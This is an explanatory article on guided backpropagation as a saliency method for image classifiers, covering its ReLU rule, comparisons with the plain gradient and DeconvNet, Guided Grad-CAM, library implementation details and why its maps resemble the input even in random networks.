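# Guided backpropagation as a saliency method: its behaviour under percentile operations and the criticisms of gradient-based saliency

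## Saliency maps and the gradients behind them

Guided backpropagation is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "horse" or "car". It dates from 2014 and is one of several methods that produce saliency maps. A saliency map is an array the size of the input image that gives each pixel a score for its relevance to the network's output. People usually view the map as a picture in which higher scores are brighter, and use it to check whether a classifier relies on the object in a photograph or on something else in it.

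Guided backpropagation changes one step of an older calculation, the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. This makes the saliency maps much sharper. It also started a long dispute, because some sharp maps barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

### From pixels to logits

Most of the classifiers in this dispute are convolutional networks. The input is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour photograph (red, green and blue). The first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often 3 × 3 pixels, with one layer of weights per colour channel, so a 3 × 3 filter for a colour image has 27 weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is a new grid, or feature map, with high values wherever the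 image matches the filter. Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that the layer uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere else too.

Each value in the feature map then goes through a ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such bend, depth would gain nothing: two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one linear layer. Many networks also have max-pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. After several rounds of this, the last layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, the logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

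$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Explanations usually start from the logit rather than the probability, since the probability of "horse" can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images to maximise a class score. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less distinct.

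### Backpropagation

Backpropagation computes derivatives layer by layer, from the output back to the input, using the chain rule. During training, it computes how the network's error depends on each weight. With the weights fixed, the same procedure can compute how a logit depends on each input pixel.

Few operations are involved. At a layer of weights, the backward signal is multiplication by the transposed weight matrix, which for a convolutional layer amounts to sliding the flipped filter over the signal. At a max-pooling layer, the signal goes to the position that held the largest value. At a ReLU, the derivative is 1 where the forward input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so the ReLU acts as a gate:

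$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0]$$

In this formula, $z$ is the ReLU's input on the forward pass, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the signal passed back towards the pixels.

A toy network shows the whole procedure. It has two pixels, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, three hidden units and one logit:

- $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$
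- $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1$
- $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1) = \text{ReLU}(-3) = 0$
- $S = 2h_1 - h_2 + 4h_3 = 5$

In the backward pass, the three hidden units receive the signals 2, −1 and 4, which are their weights in the logit. The gate of $h_3$ is closed, so the signals after the gates are 2, −1 and 0. The gradient is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1 at the first pixel and 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3 at the second. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 lifts the logit from 5 to 5.3, which matches the gradient of 3. The negative signal at $h_2$ passed through because the forward input there was positive, but guided backpropagation would have blocked it.

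### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues turned these derivatives into a saliency map. They began with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as one long vector. There the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

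$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The plain gradient map is $w$, reshaped to match the image. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass and requires no labels beyond those used to train the classifier.

Each entry measures how fast the logit changes when one pixel value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, but this does not follow from the definition of a derivative.

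The derivative also doesn't measure what would happen if part of the image disappeared. Occlusion does, by covering one patch after another with a grey square and recording how far the class score drops. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes it as the simplest approach, but it needs hundreds of runs of the network per image, which is why single-pass gradient methods were attractive. The two approaches can disagree completely. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example of what is usually called saturation, in which a unit's output equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. If both inputs are 1, a tiny change to either has no effect, so both derivatives are zero, yet removing both inputs would reduce the output to zero.

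### Why the map looks noisy

Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered bright dots, roughly concentrated around the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the derivatives themselves fluctuate rapidly. They took an image and a copy with imperceptible noise added, and tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line between the two. The derivatives swung sharply, even though the network classified every image along the line correctly. This is unsurprising in a network with ReLUs, because the slope of its function changes abruptly whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

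Differentiation also exaggerates fine detail. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows that taking the gradient amplifies small, rapid oscillations in proportion to their frequency. A ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x) is almost invisible in a function's graph, but its derivative, 10 cos(1000x), swings between −10 and 10.

It is harder to settle whether the speckle carries information. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch could not help with classification, and test accuracy hardly changed. The plain gradient was still nonzero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues concluded that such maps can be untruthful. This seems too strong, because a nonzero derivative means that the logit did vary with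 the patch. The map correctly showed the network's sensitivity, and it misleads only readers who take sensitivity for useful evidence.

More recent work also traces much of the speckle to the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were identical except for the ReLU, which they smoothed to varying degrees. The smoother the activation function, the less fine-grained speckle the plain gradient contained, on average, across three image datasets. They also looked at methods that clean up the map afterwards, such as SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. The result describes a smoother function than the one the network computes, so the cleaner map loses some accuracy about the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it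 as uncertain whether the noise encodes real learned features.

### Turning derivatives into a picture

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, each positive or negative, but a greyscale saliency map has only one brightness value per pixel, so whoever makes the map must choose what information to discard.

The first decision is how to treat the gradient's sign. A signed display uses one colour for pixels where an increase would raise the logit and another for pixels where it would lower it. An absolute display shows only the size of the effect. A third option keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white, so a positive derivative there is evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs the sign depends on the surroundings. A white ball on a dark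 background would have positive derivatives, and a dark ball on a bright background would have negative ones. They got clearer pictures of photographs from absolute values. However, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) points out, absolute values count evidence against a class the same as evidence for it.

The second decision is how to merge the colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses a recipe from SmoothGrad that takes absolute values first and then adds them. Captum, a widely used software library from Meta, adds the signed values first and by default takes the absolute value of the sum. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning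 models for data with biological variation*, compared several rules on photographs of barley grains, among them the plain maximum, and warned that some of them discard the sign. For a pixel with derivatives of 0.5 for red, −0.6 for green and 0.2 for blue, the rules give very different scores:

| Merging rule | Score | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then take the absolute value | 0.1 | Captum |
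| Largest value | 0.5 | Tětková and colleagues |
| Largest absolute value | 0.6 | Simonyan and colleagues |
| Take absolute values, then add | 1.3 | *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* |

The same pixel can therefore be nearly black in one picture and bright in another, with no difference in the network or the gradient.

Some methods also multiply the map by the input image. Smilkov and colleagues noted that this makes maps look sharper, but that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the derivatives contain no edge. If black has the value 0, a black object never shows up in the map.

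The last step is usually to cap extreme values. A few pixels tend to have derivatives far above the rest, and if the brightest sets the scale, the picture may come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the scores at the 99th percentile. The p-th percentile of a set of scores is the smallest score for which at least p per cent of the set are equal to it or lower. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 100, the 90th percentile is 9, so a cap there changes the 100 to 9 and leaves the others alone.

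Percentiles can also be used to select pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used the pixels above the 95th percentile of a map to estimate the object's colours, and those below the 30th to estimate the background's. Captum's cap resembles a percentile cutoff, but by default it applies to the highest scores that together make up 2% of the map's total, however many pixels that is.

### Measuring how similar two maps are

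Much of the evidence about guided backpropagation comes from comparing saliency maps, and comparing them by eye works poorly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the source of the best-known tests with random weights, uses several numerical measures, including Spearman rank correlation and structural similarity.

Spearman rank correlation replaces the scores in each map with their ranks and then computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. It is 1 when both maps put the pixels in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. If four pixels have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 9 in one map and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in another, the maps have a rank correlation of 1, although the scores differ. Swapping the first two scores in the second map lowers the correlation to 0.8.

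Rank correlation also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. A map with scores −4, −1, 2 and 3 has a rank correlation of −1 with its own negative, but 1 if both maps are converted to absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* computes rank correlation with and without absolute values.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two saliency maps as images, using the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in each small window. It equals 1 when the maps are identical.

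### Faithful and plausible maps

None of these measures shows whether a map accurately reflects the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. People easily confuse the two. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to images.

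*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where a map that neatly outlined the object would have looked better but misrepresented what the classifier used. The classifier recognised horses very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. For certain horse pictures, its relevance maps concentrated on the lower left corner, away from the horse, where there was a source tag. This bit of text appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and nobody had noticed it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

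That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type, and the maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels. Birchfield's textbook has a small demonstration with a convolutional network and the plain gradient. He put a white 5 × 5 square in the top left corner of every car picture in a training set of cats and cars. The resulting network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it, so it depended on the square. The peak of the plain gradient fell inside the square in 96.0% of the marked images. For a network trained without the square, the figure was 0%. A plain gradient can therefore expose a shortcut despite its speckle, at least when the shortcut is this crude.

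In both cases the proof came from changing the images and watching the output; the map alone would not have been enough. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Researchers can measure this only indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that their tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

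## How guided backpropagation computes a map

Guided backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, like the plain gradient. It differs from the plain gradient only at the ReLUs, where it also sets negative backward signals to zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper mainly about whether image classifiers need max-pooling layers.

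### From the image to the map

During the forward pass, the software stores which ReLUs received a positive input and which position held the largest value in each max-pooling block, because the backward pass needs both.

The user then chooses what to explain, usually the logit of one class. In that case, the backward signal starts as 1 at that logit and 0 at all the others. It can also start at a single neuron in a hidden layer, and the map then depends only on the layers up to that neuron. Software generally accepts any output number, including a probability. Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation*, a documentation page for a TensorFlow library, recommends the layer before the softmax, whereas the usage example in Captum's source code uses a network that outputs probabilities. Using a probability instead of a logit affects the map, because going back through the softmax also puts negative signals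 on the logits of the other classes.

The signal then moves down the network one layer at a time. Convolutional, fully connected and max-pooling layers use their ordinary derivatives. Each ReLU sets the signal to zero unless both the signal and the ReLU's forward input are positive. The cutoff is zero at every layer regardless of the other signals' values, so the rule is not a percentile operation.

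The first layer of filters sits below the lowest ReLU. Multiplying the signal by these filters' weights gives one number for each colour value of each pixel, and no further ReLU follows. Because some of the weights are negative, the map can contain negative numbers even though no negative signal left a ReLU. As with the plain gradient, someone still has to merge the colour channels and decide how to handle the signs. Xplique averages the three channels by default, so positive and negative values at the same pixel partly cancel.

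### DeconvNet and the three ReLU rules

Guided backpropagation takes its check on the backward signal from DeconvNet. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation deep inside a network. They kept that activation and set all others in its layer to zero. Then they ran the network in reverse, repeatedly undoing the pooling, applying a ReLU and applying the flipped filters until they reached the pixels.

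Max-pooling cannot be inverted exactly because it discards the smaller values. During the forward pass, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of each maximum, which they called a switch. They then returned the signal to those positions during the backward pass. They also applied a ReLU in the backward pass because feature maps in the forward pass are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

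Simonyan and colleagues then showed that DeconvNet is almost the same as backpropagation. Both apply the flipped filters, and the switches do what the derivative of max-pooling does. Only the ReLU step differs. Backpropagation looks at the sign of the forward input $z$, DeconvNet looks at the sign of the backward signal $R_{\text{out}}$, and guided backpropagation looks at both:

$$
\begin{aligned}
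\text{Plain gradient:} \quad & R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \\
\text{DeconvNet:} \quad & R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0] \\
\text{Guided backpropagation:} \quad & R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0]
\end{aligned}
$$

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call the two checks the forward ReLU and the backward ReLU. They argue that the maps partly recover the input image because of the backward ReLU and the small filters.

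### A worked example

A network with two pixels, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, is enough to make the three rules disagree. It has three hidden units and one logit:

- $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1$
- $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$
- $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = \text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$
- $S = 2h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3 = -1$

The backward signals are again the weights in the logit, and the last three columns show what each rule lets through.

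| Hidden unit | Forward input | Backward signal | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Map at $(x_1, x_2)$ | | | (1, −3) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |

For guided backpropagation, only $h_1$ still carries a signal. Its weights on the two pixels are 1 and −1, so the map is (2, −2). The second value is negative because raising $x_2$ would lower $h_1$, and $h_1$ counts in favour of the class. DeconvNet also passes the signal of 3 at $h_3$, which was inactive for this image and contributed nothing to the logit, so both values in its map have the opposite sign to the true derivatives.

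The guided map is not the derivative of the output either. If both pixels rise by 0.1, $h_1$ stays at 1 and $h_2$ rises from 3 to 3.2, so the logit falls from −1 to −1.2. The plain gradient gives the same change, 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.2, but the same calculation with the guided map gives no change. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, calling what their rule computes an "imputed version" of the gradient.

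The guided map can stay the same even when a weight change flips the sign of an entry in the plain gradient. Suppose $h_2$ had a weight of −3 in the logit instead of −1. The plain gradient would become (−1, −5), but the guided map would still be (2, −2), as it would for any other negative weight. The plain gradient would then imply that raising $x_1$ hurts the class, while the guided map would imply that it helps.

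Springenberg and colleagues justified the backward check by arguing that negative signals belong to neurons that decrease the activation being visualised. This is right at the first ReLUs the signal reaches on the backward pass. After that, the signal is no longer a derivative, and its sign can be wrong. If $x_1$ in the modified example were a hidden unit in a deeper network, it would receive a signal of 2, which would pass the check even though raising $x_1$ would lower the logit.

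With a single hidden layer, the guided map is the exact gradient of a function, in this example $2h_1 + 3h_3$, which is the logit without its negative term. In deeper networks, whether the signal at a lower ReLU is positive depends on which units above it were active. The set of blocked connections therefore changes from image to image, so the maps are not all gradients of a single trimmed network.

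### Why Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule

They replaced all the max-pooling layers in their network with convolutional layers that move the filters two positions at a time, which also shrinks the feature maps. In their best-performing design, this lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 9.74% to 9.08%. A 12-layer version for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had an error of 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which had about six times as many weights.

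Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what their ImageNet network had learned, but DeconvNet relies on switches from max-pooling layers, and the network had no such layers. Without switches, a reconstruction does not depend on any particular image, so it could show what a neuron responds to in general. This worked for the first three layers, but in higher layers DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explained that neurons there respond to many patterns that look different from one another, so no single picture can represent them. Reconstructions for these layers therefore need information from a specific image, which guided backpropagation gets from the record of which ReLUs were active.

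"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" compared guided backpropagation with ordinary backpropagation and DeconvNet. To provide the switches for DeconvNet, the paper replaced the stride of 2 in the trained network with 2 × 2 max-pooling. It then used each method to send the largest activation in the last convolutional layer, and the largest in the layer just before the softmax, back to the pixels. In the paper's assessment, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them.

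Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was somewhat unfair to DeconvNet, because the network had been trained without max-pooling. As a control, they reconstructed four images from the last layer of Caffenet, a standard network trained with max-pooling. The guided backpropagation images again looked cleaner.

All of this evidence is visual. Springenberg and colleagues called the new reconstructions significantly more accurate, but they did not measure accuracy or test whether changing the highlighted pixels would affect the neuron. They also had a narrower aim than many later users of the method. They wanted to show which part of an image activated a neuron, which is easier than explaining why a classifier chose one class over another.

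Early users also judged the maps by eye. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two images and found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps. They also ran it on four networks, ranging from AlexNet (41.8% error) to ResNet-101 (23.4%). The more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps, which they took as a sign that such maps can help explain why some networks perform better. Two images are weak evidence for this, and the four networks also differ greatly in design, which could affect the sharpness regardless of what they had learned.

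### Guided Grad-CAM

The most common extension multiplies the guided map by a second, coarser map. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, separated the animals but produced only a blurry patch over each. They combined the guided and Grad-CAM maps, hoping to get fine detail on the correct animal.

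Grad-CAM uses the ordinary gradient but stops at a late convolutional layer, usually the last. Let $A^k$ be the k-th feature map of that layer and $S_c$ the logit of class $c$. The method averages the derivatives over all $Z$ positions in each feature map, which gives that map a weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and removes negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

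For VGG-16, a widely used network with 16 layers of weights, $L^c$ has only 14 × 14 values. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided map, pixel by pixel:

$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{guided}}$$

The Grad-CAM factor is never negative, so it can weaken, strengthen or set to zero a guided value but cannot change its sign. Where the factor is 0.5, a guided value of −2 becomes −1, and where the factor is 0, the value becomes 0. Because the factor changes slowly from one pixel to the next, Grad-CAM determines which region is highlighted, while guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside it, such as stripes and whiskers.

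Selvaraju and colleagues also tested this on people. They chose images containing objects from exactly two categories, made a map for one category at a time and asked 43 online workers which category it showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with DeconvNet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the guided backpropagation maps alone apparently did not help the workers. Selvaraju and colleagues had still preferred guided backpropagation to DeconvNet for the product with Grad-CAM because it was less noisy and DeconvNet produced artefacts.

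In a second study, 54 workers saw maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly better). The average rating favoured VGG-16 with both methods, at 1.00 for guided backpropagation and 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM. But the study compared only one pair of networks, so people may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked nicer, not because the maps showed that it was more reliable.

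Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion maps, using rank correlation over 2,510 images. All three correlations were low, at 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. The extra detail from guided backpropagation therefore raised Grad-CAM's correlation by only 0.007.

The choice of software can also change the result. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. Captum copies the nearest value by default, because that method works for arrays of three, four or five dimensions. When a 14 × 14 map is enlarged this way to 224 × 224 pixels, each value fills a 16 × 16 block, and the block edges can appear in the product.

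### Where the rule applies in current software

The guided rule applies only to ReLUs, but a network may contain other activation functions or compute its ReLUs in a form that the software does not recognise. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* states that people can apply guided backpropagation and DeconvNet "generically", beyond convolutional networks. However, Captum's code searches the model only for PyTorch's ReLU modules and attaches a small function to each that changes the backward signal. Everything else keeps its ordinary derivative.

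PyTorch also lets programmers call ReLU as a plain function instead of creating a module. Captum's *FAQ* warns that guided backpropagation does not work properly in that case, but the code doesn't raise an error. If a network uses both ReLU modules and plain functions, the result is a mixture of the guided rule and the plain gradient. If it has no ReLU modules, the result is the plain gradient. A message about setting hooks on ReLU activations appears either way, so it does not confirm that the software found any ReLU modules. Comparing the output with the plain gradient will at least reveal the case where the rule was never applied.

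Papers differ slightly on how guided backpropagation applies to networks without ReLUs. Nie and colleagues treat it as identical to the plain gradient for a linear model, whereas *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* leaves it out of an analysis of linear models on the grounds that it is undefined there. Captum's behaviour matches the first view.

It is less clear whether reusing one ReLU module at several points in a network is a problem. Captum's *FAQ* advises against it for DeepLIFT, a different method that compares activations with those for a reference input. It gives no such warning for guided backpropagation, whose added function needs only the gradient that reaches it, not stored activations. Reuse does matter when explaining a hidden neuron, because if the chosen module runs more than once, the map generally describes its last run. Captum does not support guided backpropagation for models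 compiled with PyTorch's JIT, which converts them into a form that can run without Python.

Transformers, the architecture behind most recent language models and many image models, pose a deeper difficulty. They typically use GELU instead of ReLU, as *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) explains. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Unlike ReLU, it has no gate that is either open or closed. Its curve is smooth and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, where its slope falls to about −0.13.

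Two ways of writing the guided rule are equivalent for ReLU but not for activations such as GELU. The first passes the incoming signal back only if both it and the forward input are positive. The second, which Captum uses for ReLUs, computes the ordinary backward signal and then sets it to zero if it is negative. Suppose a GELU has an input of −1, where its slope is about −0.08, and receives an incoming signal of −3. The first version blocks the signal because both numbers are negative. The second multiplies −3 by −0.08 and passes the result, about 0.25. Either version could equally be called the guided rule for GELU.

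Some newer methods for such networks replace the hard gate with a smooth one. *DAVE* (2026), which explains vision transformers, writes both GELU and the similar function Swish as the input multiplied by a smooth gate. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) multiplies the backward signal by $\Phi(z/\tau)$ for both GELU and ReLU, where a larger $\tau$ makes the gate less steep. With $\tau = 1$, a unit whose forward input was −0.5 still passes on about 31% of its signal. This gate depends only on the forward input, so the method does not remove negative backward signals, the step that distinguishes guided backpropagation from the plain gradient.

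## Why the map resembles the input image

Guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable picture of the input even with an untrained network. Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a small convolutional network with random weights. The guided map showed the cat, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet maps were noise.

Treating the network as roughly linear, the usual justification for the plain gradient, does not explain the resemblance. A linear model's map shows its weights, so random weights should give a random map with any of the three ReLU rules.

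Before this theory appeared, Mahendran and Vedaldi had traced the recognisable structure to the backward ReLU in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They combined four ways of handling ReLUs with two ways of undoing max-pooling, and ran all eight versions on a photograph of a trilobite. Only the four versions that removed negative backward signals recovered the trilobite's edges. They compared the effect to the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Randomising the strengths of the waves preserves the image's edges as long as the waves keep their positions. Nie and colleagues replaced this analogy with a calculation.

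### The average of the filters that fire

Their simplest network has one layer of filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All weights come from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. A filter $w$ responds to the image patch under it, written as a vector $y$, with the dot product $w \cdot y$, and fires if this is positive.

A positive dot product means that $w$ and $y$ are less than 90 degrees apart, so every filter that fires has a positive component along the patch $y$. Each filter may also have a large component perpendicular to $y$. With random weights, all perpendicular directions are equally likely, so these components cancel in the average and only the component along $y$ remains.

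For the patch $y = (3, 4)$, the filter (1, 0) has a response of 3. Its mirror image across the line through $y$ is (−0.28, 0.96), which also has a response of 3 and is equally likely under the Gaussian distribution. The average of the two filters is (0.36, 0.48), which points in the same direction as $y$. Every filter that fires can be paired with its mirror image in this way.

The length of the average depends on the distribution. The part of $w$ along $y$ is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation $c$, and the filter fires when that number is positive. The mean of the positive half of a Gaussian is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,c$, or about $0.80c$, so

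$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid w \cdot y > 0\,] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; c\, \frac{y}{|y|}$$

For $y = (3, 4)$ and $c = 1$, this is 0.80 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.48, 0.64).

On average, half the filters do not fire. If they count as zeros, the mean over all filters is half as long as the mean over those that fire, about (0.24, 0.32). The original proof missed this factor of two, and a later version corrects it. The direction is the same either way, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in length.

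The mirror-image argument works for any isotropic distribution, meaning one that favours no direction. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tested weights drawn from a Gaussian, from another isotropic distribution, and from one that was not isotropic. Its theory predicted that the maps would deviate from the input in the non-isotropic case, but they resembled the image in all three. The effect therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of distribution.

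### What the backward ReLU adds

The backward pass multiplies each filter by the signal that reaches it. In this small network, the signal is the weight $v_i$ that connects filter $i$ at that position to the logit. The contributions of one patch to the plain gradient and to the guided map are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Plain gradient:} \quad & \sum_i v_i\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \\
\text{Guided backpropagation:} \quad & \sum_i \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]
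\end{aligned}
$$

The upper weights are independent of the filters, so the mean of each product is the product of the means. In the plain gradient, the upper weights average to zero, so about half of the filters that fire add a rough copy of the patch and the other half subtract one, leaving only random fluctuations. The backward ReLU removes the subtractions. The rectified weights $\max(v_i, 0)$ have a positive mean of $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40c$, so the copies add up.

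DeconvNet also has a positive average for the upper weights, but it includes the filters that did not fire, and the average of all the filters is zero. For $y = (3, 4)$ and $c = 1$, the means are:

| Method | Mean upper weight | Mean filter | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | (0.24, 0.32) | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | 0.40 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.40 | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.10, 0.13) |

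The forward check selects filters that resemble the patch, and the backward check stops them from cancelling. Each logit has different upper weights, but the positive parts of those weights have the same mean, so the expected map does not depend on the class.

The total map is the sum of the contributions of all patches, each placed at the patch's original position. Each contribution has the patch's direction but not its length, so the patches (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same effect. Nie and colleagues conclude that the map is approximately the input image by assuming that all patches have about the same length and ignoring the borders, where fewer patches overlap. In real photographs the lengths vary, so the formula predicts a picture with local differences in strength partly evened out, which would still be easy to recognise.

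### Why small filters matter

These are averages over a very large number of filters. For a finite number, Nie and colleagues show that on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters are enough to keep the error in the average filter below $\epsilon$, where $p$ is the number of weights in each filter. For a 3 × 3 colour filter, which has 27 weights, a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1, ignoring the factors omitted from the bound.

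In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every value in the image, so $p$ is very large. Nie and colleagues tested the effect of this on a 224 × 224 image using two networks with random weights, one with 256 convolutional filters of 7 × 7 pixels and a stride of two, and the other with 4,096 fully connected hidden units. Only the convolutional network produced a recognisable guided backpropagation map.

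They then varied the size of both networks. The convolutional maps improved as the number of filters rose from 8 to 64. For the fully connected network, they shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels to save computation, and the maps improved as the number of hidden units rose from 5,000 to 70,000. But they judged even the 70,000-unit map worse than the convolutional map with 64 filters.

A rough calculation explains most of this. With $c = 1$ and $N$ filters, the average filter typically differs from its true value by about $\sqrt{p/2N}$, while the true value has a length of only 0.40. The bound also leaves out the benefit of overlapping patches in convolution. With these 7 × 7 filters, each pixel belongs to about 12 patches and lines up with a different filter weight in each. If the errors were independent, adding the patches would reduce the relative error by a factor of about 3.5.

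| Network | Weights per filter or unit | Filters or units | Error for one patch | Error after overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 147 | 64 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| Convolutional | 147 | 256 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected, full image | 150,528 | 4,096 | 4.29 | No overlap |
| Fully connected, small image | 12,288 | 70,000 | 0.30 | No overlap |

The fully connected network on the full image has an error more than ten times as long as the vector it should recover, which is consistent with the noise in its map. By this estimate, 64 filters and 70,000 fully connected units should do about equally well. Nie and colleagues preferred the convolutional map, but they compared the two maps by eye, and noise may be less distracting in a larger picture.

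### Max-pooling and deeper networks

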